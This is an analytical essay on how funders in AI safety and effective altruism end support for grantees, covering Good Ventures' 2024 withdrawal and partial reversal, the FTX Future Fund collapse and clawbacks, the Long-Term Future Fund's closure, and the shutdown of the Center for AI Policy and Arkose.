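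The public list of exits is also incomplete. Open Philanthropy wrote in its review of 2024 that its database generally left out grants from donors other than Good Ventures, who provided about 15 percent of the money it raised or directed that year. It was considering dropping the database because Good Ventures publishes nearly the same one. More importantly, the database doesn't record when support lapses or when another organization takes over a whole line of funding, as Kairos did with university groups. The five exit grants therefore show how Open Philanthropy has sometimes ended support, but not how often it has done so without an exit grant.

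Open Philanthropy has also used the label "exit grant" outside AI. It gave Crate Free USA, which campaigns against confining pregnant pigs in small crates, an exit grant of $69,900 over two years. But Good Ventures did not announce exit grants as its method when it made its largest public withdrawal.

### The withdrawal of June 2024

Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of "sub-causes" (topics within its larger focus areas) and to stop entering new causes by default, though it still expected to increase its overall giving through Open Philanthropy. It told the immediately affected grantees privately before publishing a statement. Open Philanthropy's chief executive shared the statement, with comments, with the effective altruism community on June 14 (Berger, 2024, *An update from Good Ventures*).

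The sub-causes made up less than 5 percent of Good Ventures' annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area, but the effect on a grantee can be much larger. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which tries to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp, had relied on Open Philanthropy for 80 to 90 percent of its money. A small cut can also end all work on a neglected question. If a focus area spends $100 million a year, and $8 million of that supports the only six groups studying the question, the funder can drop all six and still stay under 10 percent.

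In a statement, Good Ventures apologized to grantees and stressed that the decision did not reflect the value of their work, but it did not name the organizations affected. An organization that wanted to cite the statement to other funders had to tell them it was among those dropped, and they had to trust it or ask Open Philanthropy.

Berger also apologized for the unpleasant surprise and for Open Philanthropy's failure to anticipate it. He said its staff had not made the decision but would now face a higher bar for grants that took up the donors' time. He called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, one of the organizations that lost funding, predicted that staff would now be unable to make a "non-trivial" share of the grants they considered most valuable. Berger agreed with that description but thought it was a matter of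 judgment whether the shift was "huge", as Habryka had also called it. A cut of under 5 percent in dollars can remove a larger share of the value if the dropped grants were unusually good, but neither man offered a way to measure that.

Neither announcement promised final grants or a minimum notice period. Some grantees still had time because their existing grants had long to run. The Shrimp Welfare Project's grant lasted until the end of 2025, about 18 months after the announcement. One reader compared the situation to American rules on mass layoffs, which require longer notice partly because many people will look for similar jobs in the same place at once. The comparison is apt because when a dominant funder leaves a topic, its former grantees all approach the same few remaining donors, and each needs more time than if it alone had lost funding.

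### The donors' reasons

Good Ventures said it withdrew because each new cause took up its leaders' time and attention, and they wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, ones they felt more committed to. It had added many causes within a couple of years while approaching the rate of giving at which its founders could spend their fortune in their lifetimes.

Many readers doubted that limited capacity was the real reason. They didn't see why a small program on digital minds would take more of a donor's time than technical AI safety, a much larger field. Some suspected that the explanation was a polite way of saying that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz disagreed with the grants or feared for their reputations.

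Moskovitz, who joined the discussion, partly confirmed the first suspicion. He thought the dropped areas were probably valuable, but he lacked conviction about some of them. For example, he had long considered whether insect welfare deserved money that could help chickens, cows or pigs, and remained unconvinced. Even a small grant could take energy to defend, and he said he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to leave such choices to it. He and his colleagues had first tried to remove individual grants, but they couldn't predict well enough which ones would cause trouble, so they cut whole categories.

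Moskovitz objected strongly to summaries that reduced all this to public relations. He said that his attention, political influence and capacity for stress were limited too, and that he felt responsible for whatever his money supported. He gave the example of a 2019 grant to a group that later backed Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still blamed Moskovitz.

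Habryka replied that the unusual topics had helped attract talented people and other large donors, including Jaan Tallinn, to AI safety, so dropping them to protect the field's reputation could leave it with less support. Moskovitz questioned whether his earlier grants had brought in those donors. He also suggested that Habryka treat the episode as evidence of how these ideas struck potential supporters, since Moskovitz was one and they had put him off. Both effects may be real. To begin to find out which is larger, researchers would need to interview donors who joined the field and some who stayed away.

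Limited attention is a good reason to end support but a poor reason to skip a final grant, because a lump sum of general support takes little time to make once the decision to leave is final. The money was also still available. Good Ventures, for instance, kept its farm animal budget unchanged and planned to spend the savings on other work for farmed animals. The donors' best reply is that a long exit keeps them responsible for a grantee they no longer want to support. But in the Boudin case, people kept blaming Moskovitz long after the grant. This weakens the reply, because another year of funding would add fairly little to an association that lasts anyway.

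Some readers proposed a more radical exit, in which Good Ventures would give a large endowment to an independent organization to spend as it liked. Moskovitz had once suggested this to his team, who persuaded him that the public would still hold him responsible. Habryka agreed about the reputational problem but thought the endowment would have been worth it because the field would have gained a second independent source of money.

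### Digital minds and Lightcone

Research on digital minds asks whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Berger gave it as an example of an area that Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. Some researchers therefore lost money they had hoped to receive. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, believed it had lost significant funding for the subject, though a staff member called this estimate speculative. The group had found some short-term replacement funding but no long-term commitments, according to a reply in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a public request for information later in 2024.

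Moskovitz had worried that such research might lead people to think AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious, as in the Terminator films. He later clarified that he was not arguing against the research and that he counted digital minds among the beings whose welfare matters. He hoped another donor would fund it and explain it to the public.

Groups working on neglected animals fared better, mainly because of one new donor. The Navigation Fund agreed to fill the funding gaps at Wild Animal Initiative and the Shrimp Welfare Project through 2026, and to sustain Rethink Priorities' work on insects for the same period. This gave the Shrimp Welfare Project about one extra year of funding. The groups avoided an immediate crisis but still depended heavily on a single funder. A new body, the Arthropoda Foundation, took on coordinating funding for scientists who study insect sentience, but it had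 not yet replaced all the funding they had lost.

Lightcone Infrastructure's case was the most bitter. Lightcone runs LessWrong, the main discussion site of the rationalist community, which has been closely connected with AI safety since the field began. It also runs Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave it about $4.5 million in September 2022 and then $2.96 million over two years in October 2023, mostly for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects.

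Lightcone lost its support in stages. Before the June announcement, Open Philanthropy had already stopped funding Lightcone's programs other than LessWrong. Habryka said this was a large part of why he stopped developing Lightspeed Grants, a program meant to help new donors give to the field. After the announcement, according to a reply in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, Habryka reported that none of Lightcone's work could receive Good Ventures' money any longer. Lightcone received none of the five labeled exit grants. It probably had some money left from its two-year 2023 grants, but this was not a final grant planned for the end of support.

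Moskovitz objected to the culture around Lightcone. Rationalists try to judge an argument separately from the person who makes it and from its political associations. Moskovitz thought this habit made room for people whose views he despised, and he was tired of learning that he had paid to give them a platform. Habryka answered that any working forum will host people its creators dislike. He wanted Lightcone evaluated on its effect on AI risk, which both men prioritized, and called a ban on a whole community extreme.

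The Lightspeed case shows that a funder planning an exit may be cutting the projects that would bring in its replacements. A skeptical reader reasonably asked why Open Philanthropy should pay to build a system for another rich donor. Habryka answered that Lightspeed was supposed to attract donors beyond its existing one, Tallinn. Moskovitz expressed regret for the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility.

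Lightcone survived, and by 2026 Habryka was launching Lightcone Commons with Moskovitz among the expected donors.

### Would a public list have helped?

Good Ventures hoped that other donors would take over some of the opportunities it was leaving, but neither it nor Open Philanthropy published a list of them. Readers asked for one almost immediately. Small donors cannot fill a gap they don't know about, and people about to start an organization need to know if their most likely funder has left the field. In his post, Berger had named only digital minds and invited interested donors to get in touch. One reader pointed out that a donor who cared about insects or wild animals would not have learned from the post that Good Ventures was leaving those areas too.

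Moskovitz refused to give details because he expected each one to start another argument. In his experience, explaining decisions to the effective altruism community mostly gave people more to attack, so he would "choose to be less legible instead". He also believed that donors could be reached privately, and said that Open Philanthropy was already talking to some. This is a serious point, because a foundation that gives away millions can call Open Philanthropy and ask what has lost funding, and the Navigation Fund did step in without a published list.

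However, the secrecy probably did little to prevent argument. Readers soon assembled their own list, which included wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, digital minds and gene editing, and they argued over the decision in well over a hundred comments. Months later, the person who asked which organizations had lost funding still thought that knowledge of the gaps was scattered across the community. Private conversations help large, well-connected donors much more than they help small donors and new organizations.

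Publishing a list of organizations would have been harder to justify, because some grantees may want to have a plan before staff or donors learn that they have lost their main funder. In a small field, even the name of a sub-cause can identify a grantee, so Good Ventures could have waited a few months to give grantees time to prepare, then published the sub-causes and let each organization decide whether to identify itself. That would have given other donors most of the information they needed without requiring Moskovitz to defend every individual decision.

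Accounts also differed on whether Open Philanthropy would help new donors fund the dropped areas. Berger said that it would. An anonymous commenter was fairly confident that staff had been told the work was over, and said that former grantees' accounts of how free staff were to seek other donors did not match Berger's. Habryka doubted that a new donor should work through Open Philanthropy, because its staff might keep weighing Moskovitz's concerns when advising others. Moskovitz said he would welcome more donors and would even leave Open Philanthropy's board. Still, a grantee in one of these areas in 2024 could not safely assume that its old grantmaker would find it a new donor.

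### The partial reversal of October 2025

On October 1, 2025, less than 16 months after the withdrawal, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again willing to support work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of proposals in right-of-center AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as research on the long-term future, though only case by case for the time being. The announcement did not mention insects, wild animals or Lightcone. Open Philanthropy played down the importance of the change because by then it could also take promising proposals to other donors.

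A reversal like this strengthens the case for long exit grants. A group given one year of funding in June 2024 would have run out of money about three and a half months before Good Ventures changed its mind. With 18 months of funding, it would have lasted until December 2025 and could have applied again with its team intact. A funder that drops a topic because its donors have limited time, not because the work is bad, should expect that it may want to return. If it does, keeping a good team together for six more months will have cost much less than rebuilding it.

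### Did the withdrawal cause the exit grants?

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy has publicly connected any of the five exit grants to the June 2024 decision, so any connection is an inference. That inference is much more plausible for some grantees than others.

This explanation is weakest for CAIS, whose exit grant came eight months before the announcement. Moskovitz said that selective cuts had preceded the broad ones, but he did not mention CAIS. An ordinary disagreement about CAIS's work or its need for money would fit the dates equally well.

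FAI is the most suggestive case. Its exit grant came one month after the announcement, and when Good Ventures partly reversed course, it reopened funding for right-of-center AI policy, which is FAI's field. In between, people argued publicly over whether Open Philanthropy would fund anything on the American right. Habryka said that several people at or close to Open Philanthropy had told him it was very hesitant to do so. Others pointed to older grants, such as one in 2021 for criminal justice work at the American Conservative Union. Another participant had an AI model search the list of 2024 grants and concluded that there were no public counterexamples from that year. The FAI grant appears to be one, but it is weak evidence against Habryka's claim because it was an exit grant. Still, FAI's previous grant was 13 months old and may simply have reached its end.

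A policy against community-building grants focused on high school students or minors may instead explain the cases of SPARC, FABRIC and Non-Trivial. The head of Leaf, an educational program for teenagers, reported that Open Philanthropy had adopted this policy. SPARC fits that description exactly, and the other two probably fit it in part. The policy may have come from the donors' withdrawal or from a separate decision by Open Philanthropy's staff. Leaf was short of money, partly because of the policy, and its head knew of no funder that had stepped in.

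## What happens to grantees when a fund closes or hands over its work?

After Good Ventures left several topics in 2024, its former grantees still had someone to contact, and their existing grants continued. When a fund closes, someone else has to pay its promised grants, answer pending applications and consider renewals. In November 2022 a large funder of AI safety collapsed so suddenly that no one was ready to do any of this. In three later cases, one in 2025 and two in 2026, the people who ran the programs planned the ending.

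### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund belonged to the charitable foundation of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. It launched in February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June, it had put $132 million into 262 grants and investments. In *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, Howcroft (2023) counted at least 20 researchers at top universities with grants of more than $100,000 each.

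The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10 in an open letter, apologizing that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and grantees still waiting for payment had no notice period.

One of them, Korbinian Kettnaker, had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, expecting a $158,000 grant. Fees and living costs came to about £45,000 a year. His college gave him until January 31, less than 12 weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, to find other money. He found none, asked to put his place on hold, and left on February 1.

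### Why grantees feared for money they already had

Grantees who had already been paid risked a clawback, in which a bankrupt company's estate reclaims past payments to repay creditors. Howcroft reported that payments made from August 13 onward, in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, could be at risk. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month and threatened legal action, but did not mention the Future Fund. A lawyer who had heard from about a dozen grantees, with $100,000 to $2 million each, said none had received a formal demand and many would wait. The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to file claims.

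The risk of having to return a grant can stop an organization's work. If a group had spent $900,000 of a $1.2 million FTX grant, a demand for the whole grant would leave it $900,000 short, so a cautious board might stop spending long before it knew whether a demand would come.

The 90-day period was also a poor guide to how much a grantee might have to repay. A commenter on *The EA Infrastructure Fund seems to have paused its grantmaking*, a forum question from December 2022, pointed out that other rules cover earlier payments if the company was already insolvent when it made them. The commenter added that a protection for charitable gifts applies only to gifts from individuals, so it would not help FTX's grantees if a company had paid them.

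Effective Ventures, a charity that hosted many effective altruism projects, paid the FTX estate $26,786,503. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, that was all the money it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. BERI, a nonprofit that supports university researchers, also returned all its FTX funds. Both organizations settled, so their cases do not show what a court would have ordered.

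By 2024 the FTX estate had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without litigation, according to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. Its lawyers started with the largest of the more than 1,200 donations on their list. They concluded that pursuing the smallest would cost more than it would recover, but by then many people with grants under $50,000 had already received clawback letters.

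The FTX estate did sue some grantees, including Lightcone Infrastructure and the Center for Applied Rationality in May 2024 (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). Lightcone said that it had received around $4 million and spent almost all of it before the collapse, and that the estate had rejected Lightcone's offer of a large share of its remaining assets.

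### Emergency help

On the day the fund's staff resigned, Open Philanthropy, the largest potential source of replacement funding, paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community growth for about a month. It promised to honor existing commitments and to prevent harmful disruption to its core grantees. It also expected to be more selective about new grants, because FTX's grantees would now be competing for its money and its own capital had fallen with the stock market.

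Readers disagreed about how much Open Philanthropy should help FTX's grantees. One wanted it to raise its spending significantly for about a year. Another replied that FTX's approval did not make a project worth funding, and suggested exit grants of about three months to help people move on. A third proposed asking the former FTX team which of its grants it was most enthusiastic about. That would have saved time because the team had already investigated the projects, though Open Philanthropy would still have needed to check the team's judgment.

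Open Philanthropy then invited applications from people who had never received their FTX money, people who wanted to set theirs aside for creditors, and others whose funding the collapse had disrupted. The form was short, and one applicant reported being told not to write anything new. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer non-urgent applications within six weeks, but might take longer if it was unsure where its new funding bar would be. It would consider the benefits of continuity but otherwise apply its usual standard, and it warned that a sizeable fraction of applicants might not meet it.

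Open Philanthropy did not expect to insure grantees against clawbacks. One reader thought insurance would be a cheap way to spare them stress, but another explained that it could backfire. Claimants can collect more money from someone with insurance, so they are more likely to sue and less willing to settle for a small sum. Insurance would also have been hard to design for grantees who felt morally obliged to return money that the law let them keep.

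The call led Open Philanthropy to give a total of $753,162 to help individuals change careers. It recorded its grants to affected organizations separately. Smaller donors could move faster. On November 13, Nonlinear, an effective altruism nonprofit, offered bridge funding of less than $10,000 through a form that took under ten minutes. That would have covered about two months of Kettnaker's costs, enough to help with rent while he looked for other money but far too little to keep a PhD going. A job-matching service followed on November 21, in a post linked from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*.

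FTX's collapse also delayed grants from funds that were still operating. Effective Ventures hosted the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism groups and projects. High Impact Engineers had a grant approved in September 2022, but in November it heard that Effective Ventures had paused payments. According to its reply to *The EA Infrastructure Fund seems to have paused its grantmaking*, it later signed a grant agreement and was still waiting for the money in December. The head of the funds said they were still paying grantees, though more slowly than usual. In this case, Effective Ventures' exposure to FTX may well have mattered more than the fund's own finances, though grantees rarely ask which charity holds the money when choosing between funders.

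### The Long-Term Future Fund under strain

Effective Ventures also hosted the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported individuals and small projects since 2017, mostly in AI safety in its later years. Monthly applications to the fund rose from 35 in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023. Meanwhile, the fund expected less money, so it raised its bar for funding at the end of 2022. Based on the fund's own ratings, the new bar would have excluded 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year.

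By July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, enough for about one month of grants. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that were above its new bar. The fund wanted to make these grants, but some applicants did not know about the hold. One had applied in late April and emailed twice over four months without an answer. The fund apologized and sent an explanation. An early message saying "probably not before autumn" would have taken almost no effort and let the applicant look elsewhere.

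Open Philanthropy had provided about 45 percent of the fund's money in 2022. In 2023, EA Funds, which ran the fund, announced that Open Philanthropy would give two dollars for every dollar donated over six months, up to $3.5 million, instead of making another fixed grant. The stated aim was to make the fund less dependent on Open Philanthropy and its views.

The match left applicants with much of the risk that donations would fall short. The fund expected about $120,000 a month from other donors, which the match would increase to $360,000, but it saw $1 million a month of projects worth funding. To claim the full match, it needed to raise $1.75 million in six months. At the expected rate of donations, it would have received only $1.44 million of the $3.5 million in matching funds. Independence from a large donor may be good for a fund in the long run, but its applicants lose out if new donors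 don't appear in time.

In early 2025 the fund could not make grants with an end date after August 31, so someone who applied in mid-February and waited a month for an answer could plan only about five and a half months of work. The fund later lifted the limit and confirmed that active projects would not have to return unspent money in August. It did not explain the restriction when an applicant asked. The cause may have been that Effective Ventures was separating from all its projects, a process it had expected to take one to two years from late 2023.

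By summer 2026 the fund was giving roughly $3 million a year, according to the digest *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which also warned applicants of possible delays during a "transitional period". That was less than 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025. But the fund was more important to applicants than one would expect from its size, because it accepted requests for as little as $5,000 from people without an organization.

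### Closing the fund

The Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure on August 11, 2026. It had made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, or about $43,000 each on average.

Caleb Parikh, head of the Long-Term Future Fund, gave several reasons for closing it in the fund's announcement. Few other funders made AI safety grants in 2017, but several now had high-volume programs. The fund relied on part-time managers who worked mostly in research, policy or running organizations, and they had other work that seemed more valuable. The fund's host, by then the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), benefited from dedicated staff who could process many small grants, but Parikh did not think full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop deep views about the field.

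Parikh also said that some of the grants the fund was most excited about went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy advocacy. These unusual grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risk for CEA, so he had begun to limit what he would consider. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable and called his decision a matter of preference. CEA also hosts the fund's successor, so applicants with legally awkward projects have some reason to worry, although CEA is working on better procedures for such grants.

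A closing fund first has to set aside enough money to cover what it owes on existing grants and the cost of closing. This protects people with signed agreements, whereas Future Fund grantees were competing with FTX's customers and other creditors. The fund can then decide who should give away the rest, which is harder because the managers who know the applicants best are usually leaving.

The Long-Term Future Fund's old managers were to allocate up to three quarters of its balance, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and the rest was to seed the Transformative AI Fund, a new fund at CEA. The tentative list for the Lightcone round included about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, and the Transformative AI Fund reported a seed grant of about $1 million.

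This arrangement had an obvious conflict of interest, because Oliver Habryka both helped manage the old fund and runs Lightcone. Lightcone waived its usual fees, which would have been about $100,000 on $2 million, but it still gained a larger first round. The old fund's donors also benefited, because the people they had trusted would still judge most of the grants.

The managers said their duty was to achieve the most expected impact with donors' money. They could instead have reserved part of the balance for exit grants to people partway through a project. A quarter of $3 million would have paid for about 17 average-sized grants. These might have helped individuals with no savings, but many of the fund's grants were for a single task or a few months of training, and nobody expected those to be renewed. Letting former grantees compete in the Lightcone round was probably the better use of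 most of the money, provided they knew about it in time.

### Where applicants could go the next day

The old fund moved almost all its live applications to Lightcone Commons where applicants had given permission. Those applicants could edit their applications until the August 23 deadline, 12 days after the closure. Lightcone aimed to announce its recommendations by October 23, and donors then had two months to pay. The table lists the choices on August 12.

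| Situation | Where to apply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Live application, permission to share it | Already in Lightcone Commons | Money might not arrive until late December |
| Live application, no permission | Lightcone Commons or the Transformative AI Fund | Has to apply again |
| New AI project needing $50,000 | Either | The new fund expected to reply slowly at first |
| Biosecurity or nuclear project unrelated to AI | Lightcone Commons | Needs a donor or evaluator there who values it |

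Applicants with little money faced a long wait. An applicant who moved to Lightcone in August could wait more than ten weeks for a decision and four months for payment, while the old fund's median response time in 2022 and early 2023 was 29 days. *Lightcone Commons* also warned that sending money to Russia or India was close to impossible.

EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* invites applications for small early-stage grants at any time, so the new fund serves nearly the same people as the old one. The clearest gap is in biosecurity and nuclear work, which the new fund supports only where it overlaps with AI. A pandemic prevention project that didn't involve AI might have qualified for the old fund, but the new one would reject it.

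A second gap may appear if the new fund doesn't raise more money. An earlier defense of the old fund, *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, put the minimum useful scale at well over $1 million a year and argued that proposed alternatives often shut down quickly or did less than planned. By that standard, the seed grant is too small to keep the new fund going for a year. But the new fund is starting with more than most alternatives have, including full-time staff, Parikh as an adviser and a host with an existing donor base. EA Funds promised its first quarterly report, which should include figures on how it is doing, before the end of 2026.

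### Why the old name had to go

Parikh argued in the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. If CEA had kept the name and changed only the managers, the new team would have started with a reputation it hadn't earned, whether good or bad. With a new name, donors have to judge the new fund afresh.

At least one donor organization did this, which slowed the flow of money. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, runs a Risks and Resilience Fund for small donors. Since 2023 that fund had relied on only two grantmakers, the Long-Term Future Fund and a public fund at Longview Philanthropy. When both announced they were closing, Giving What We Can concluded that its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund did not apply to that fund's successor, according to *Our plans for the Risks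 and Resilience Fund*.

It approached eight possible replacements for evaluation in 2026, and only one, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready. Donations that arrived before October would still go to the two closing funds for their last rounds. Some later donations might go to the nuclear fund, but the rest would wait for evaluations in early 2027.

Choosing the honest name therefore disadvantages applicants, because some donations that would once have reached a similar fund are going unspent for several months. It is still the better choice, because donors who later discovered a new team behind a familiar name might have stopped giving altogether.

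### Longview's fund for small donors

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises very rich donors, but from August 2022 it also ran the Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to anyone. More than 2,000 people gave to it, and it granted over $3.5 million to organizations working on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* gives two reasons for the closure: a public fund needs sustained attention, and Longview has a greater advantage in advising major donors. Donations in progress could join a final round if they arrived by September 30, 2026.

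The closure probably hurts donors more than grantees. The fund gave less than $1 million a year on average, while Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025. An AI organization that loses a grant from the public fund may still get money from major donors Longview advises or from Longview's private fund. The private fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Longview also has a specialized fund for nuclear policy.

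Groups working on engineered pathogens have less obvious options. Longview's notice referred donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, which had itself been passing money to the Emerging Challenges Fund. Donors who followed that advice in September would have helped fund the same final round, and those who followed it in October would have had to wait for Giving What We Can's evaluations. Because the Long-Term Future Fund was closing too, small donors lost both funds through which Giving What We Can had been sending their money to this work. Giving What We Can lists a Founders Pledge fund for global catastrophic risks as one alternative, but has not yet evaluated it.

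### Handing university groups to Kairos

In 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its program for university groups and passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded about a year earlier that was already mentoring such groups. The change took effect as soon as Open Philanthropy published it, but Kairos announced its own program at the same time, so student organizers could apply there that day.

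Open Philanthropy also gave its reasons, which it had not done for its five exit grants in AI safety and education. It preferred to move small grant programs elsewhere when it could, and it thought organizers needed more active support than it had provided. It said its view of the groups' value had not changed.

Kairos told organizers that the bar and the amount of money would stay about the same. New fellows would get mentoring and an initial $500 for their group, then more money based on a budget. Applications for the fellowship closed on August 6, but experienced organizers who needed only money could apply all year. Groups without a legal entity would receive a spending card through BERI instead of a bank transfer, which simplified their taxes but prevented them from building up a reserve.

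Kairos had not worked out how to pay graduate students for their time, though BERI might hire them as contractors or employees. Kairos accepted only groups focused on AI safety or policy. Effective altruism groups had to apply to CEA, which had taken over their funding in an earlier handover. A student group working on pandemics, for example, would therefore have fit neither program unless it was also an effective altruism group.

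For most AI safety groups, this was the smoothest of the four endings, because they could apply to a similar program without waiting for a new fund to raise money. The source of the money hardly changed, however. In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, including its support for groups. If Coefficient does not renew that grant, many student groups could lose support at the same time, and few will know anyone at Coefficient to ask for more time. Kairos could limit the damage by reserving enough to pay each group's expenses for one last semester.

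## What happens when support lapses without a last grant?

When Open Philanthropy stopped funding student groups, the groups could apply to Kairos the same day. But two AI safety nonprofits ran out of money in 2025 after applying almost everywhere for funding: the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress, and Arkose, which introduced experienced machine learning researchers to AI safety. Neither reported receiving a last grant. Nearly all public information about the closures comes from the grantees' side, because the funders that turned them down have published almost nothing about their reasons.

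### The Center for AI Policy

The center began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It wanted Congress to require independent audits of the most advanced AI systems and to let a small government office block the release of any system without an adequate audit. It was a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can lobby freely but whose donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

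According to Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, several donors in 2024 wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Finding and hiring one employee took about 80 hours, while raising the money for a year of that person's pay took about one hour. So the center hired as quickly as it could find suitable people and reached its full team of ten in January 2025.

Four months later the center had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. Green-Lowe published an appeal in May, warning that the center would close unless it found money within 30 days. Eight possible funders had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund. It was still hoping for money from five others, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported it before, probably wouldn't pay until September or October. The center needed about $400,000 to get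 from June to September.

The appeal listed 406 meetings with congressional staff, 20 events and 46 appearances in mainstream media. Three congressional offices had accepted the center's edits to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. The center was the only organization listed as endorsing a bill to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these figures measure activity. The edits may be the most important item, but outsiders can't check them because the center followed Washington custom and didn't name the offices. A former employee who wrote a long defense of the center admitted that its staff didn't really know how much impact it had.

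Green-Lowe saw no sensible way to shrink the center. Two lobbyists already covered all 535 members of Congress, and when the center had tried to work without some of its other roles, congressional offices had asked questions it couldn't answer. But until then the center had done its work with about six full-time staff on average. If it had stayed at six from January, and its costs had been proportionally lower, it would have had roughly $360,000 in May, enough to last until mid-September.

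Small donors could do little at that point. One reader worried that the center might close anyway but gave $10,000, which paid for about two days of its operations.

Kraus wrote in the center's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that the center was shutting down for lack of funding. In their last normal week, staff finished an article, a podcast episode, and an estimate of what the center's model legislation would cost to implement. They had also submitted fifteen proposals for adding AI safety measures to the annual defense and spending bills, and were planning to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn.

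A successor could build on some of the earlier work. The model legislation was public, the website stayed up, and the former employee had compiled a package of internal documents for anyone who wanted to try again. Green-Lowe maintained the legal entity and offered to return if funding became available. The contacts in congressional offices were harder to preserve, because they depended on people whom Green-Lowe had by then encouraged to look for other jobs.

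### Whose fault was it?

The former employee first assumed that funders simply opposed advocacy, but changed position after talking to people who knew them. Several of these people said the center's most serious mistake was hiring too quickly. Some employees didn't suit their roles, the team lacked technical expertise, and a restructuring solved only part of the problem. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the center's mission, and two founding members left early. These admissions deserve considerable weight because the former employee wanted the center to survive.

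Funders' general attitude to advocacy may also have mattered. They worried that clumsy lobbying could make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in a bad law, and that a weak group would use up the little time congressional staff have for the subject. The former employee accepted that these risks justify a higher bar for funding advocacy than for funding research, but thought funders had set it too high. The former employee's rough guess was that less than 3 percent of AI safety money went to direct lobbying, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 15 percent.

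Green-Lowe blamed the makeup of the funders' staff, counting about four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate on AI safety grantmaking teams. Grantmakers who used to be researchers may well find research easier to judge. But a bias against lobbying would not explain why funders rejected this group and supported other advocacy groups. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed several such groups.

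### Arkose

Arkose was much smaller. Its founder, Vael Gates, started with a team of three and money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, then handed over to a new executive director, Victoria Brook, and stayed on as an adviser. Each week staff emailed 200 to 500 machine learning professionals to offer a call, and 2.3 percent responded. On the calls, which averaged 37 minutes, staff explained why advanced AI might be dangerous and suggested research topics, jobs or funding sources that fitted the person's background.

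Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke to 311 professionals. Straight after the call, 52 percent filled in a form, and 78 percent of those, about 126 people, said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. The share of all 311 who benefited would be 41 percent if none of those who didn't answer had benefited, and 89 percent if all of them had.

Even the lower figure would be good for a single phone call if the answers were reliable, but people who have just received free advice tend to be polite about it, and few can know within minutes whether it will change their work. Responses to a form Arkose sent after six months showed that people had taken a variety of concrete steps, but Arkose did not publish individual cases for privacy reasons. In its crowdfunding appeal, staff judged that 46 percent of the researchers they had found by email knew nothing about AI safety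 before the call.

Arkose needed $200,000. With the money it had left, this would pay for another year and 300 to 800 more calls, or $250 to $670 of new money per call. Arkose reported that several funders had said it was just short of their bar. It then turned to Manifund, a site where donors pay only if a project reaches its minimum. One person was interested in pledging $8,000 if the total came close. Arkose later withdrew the request and closed.

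By then Arkose had applied to every major funder interested in bringing people into AI safety, and several minor ones. It got little feedback, and often none. When a reader asked why funders had said no, Arkose could only guess that they feared a call that went badly might put senior researchers off AI safety. It decided not to redesign its program around objections it didn't know, which was sensible with so little money left. It left its reading list and database of researchers online, and Brook offered to talk to anyone planning something similar.

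### How one refusal leads to the next

A reader commenting on the center's appeal explained why its impressive record wasn't enough to justify a donation. Large funders usually know more than the public and have strong reasons to keep criticism private, so when all of them have passed on a well-known organization, there is probably a problem outsiders can't see. This is a form of adverse selection, in which the opportunities left to less informed donors are disproportionately those that better-informed donors have rejected.

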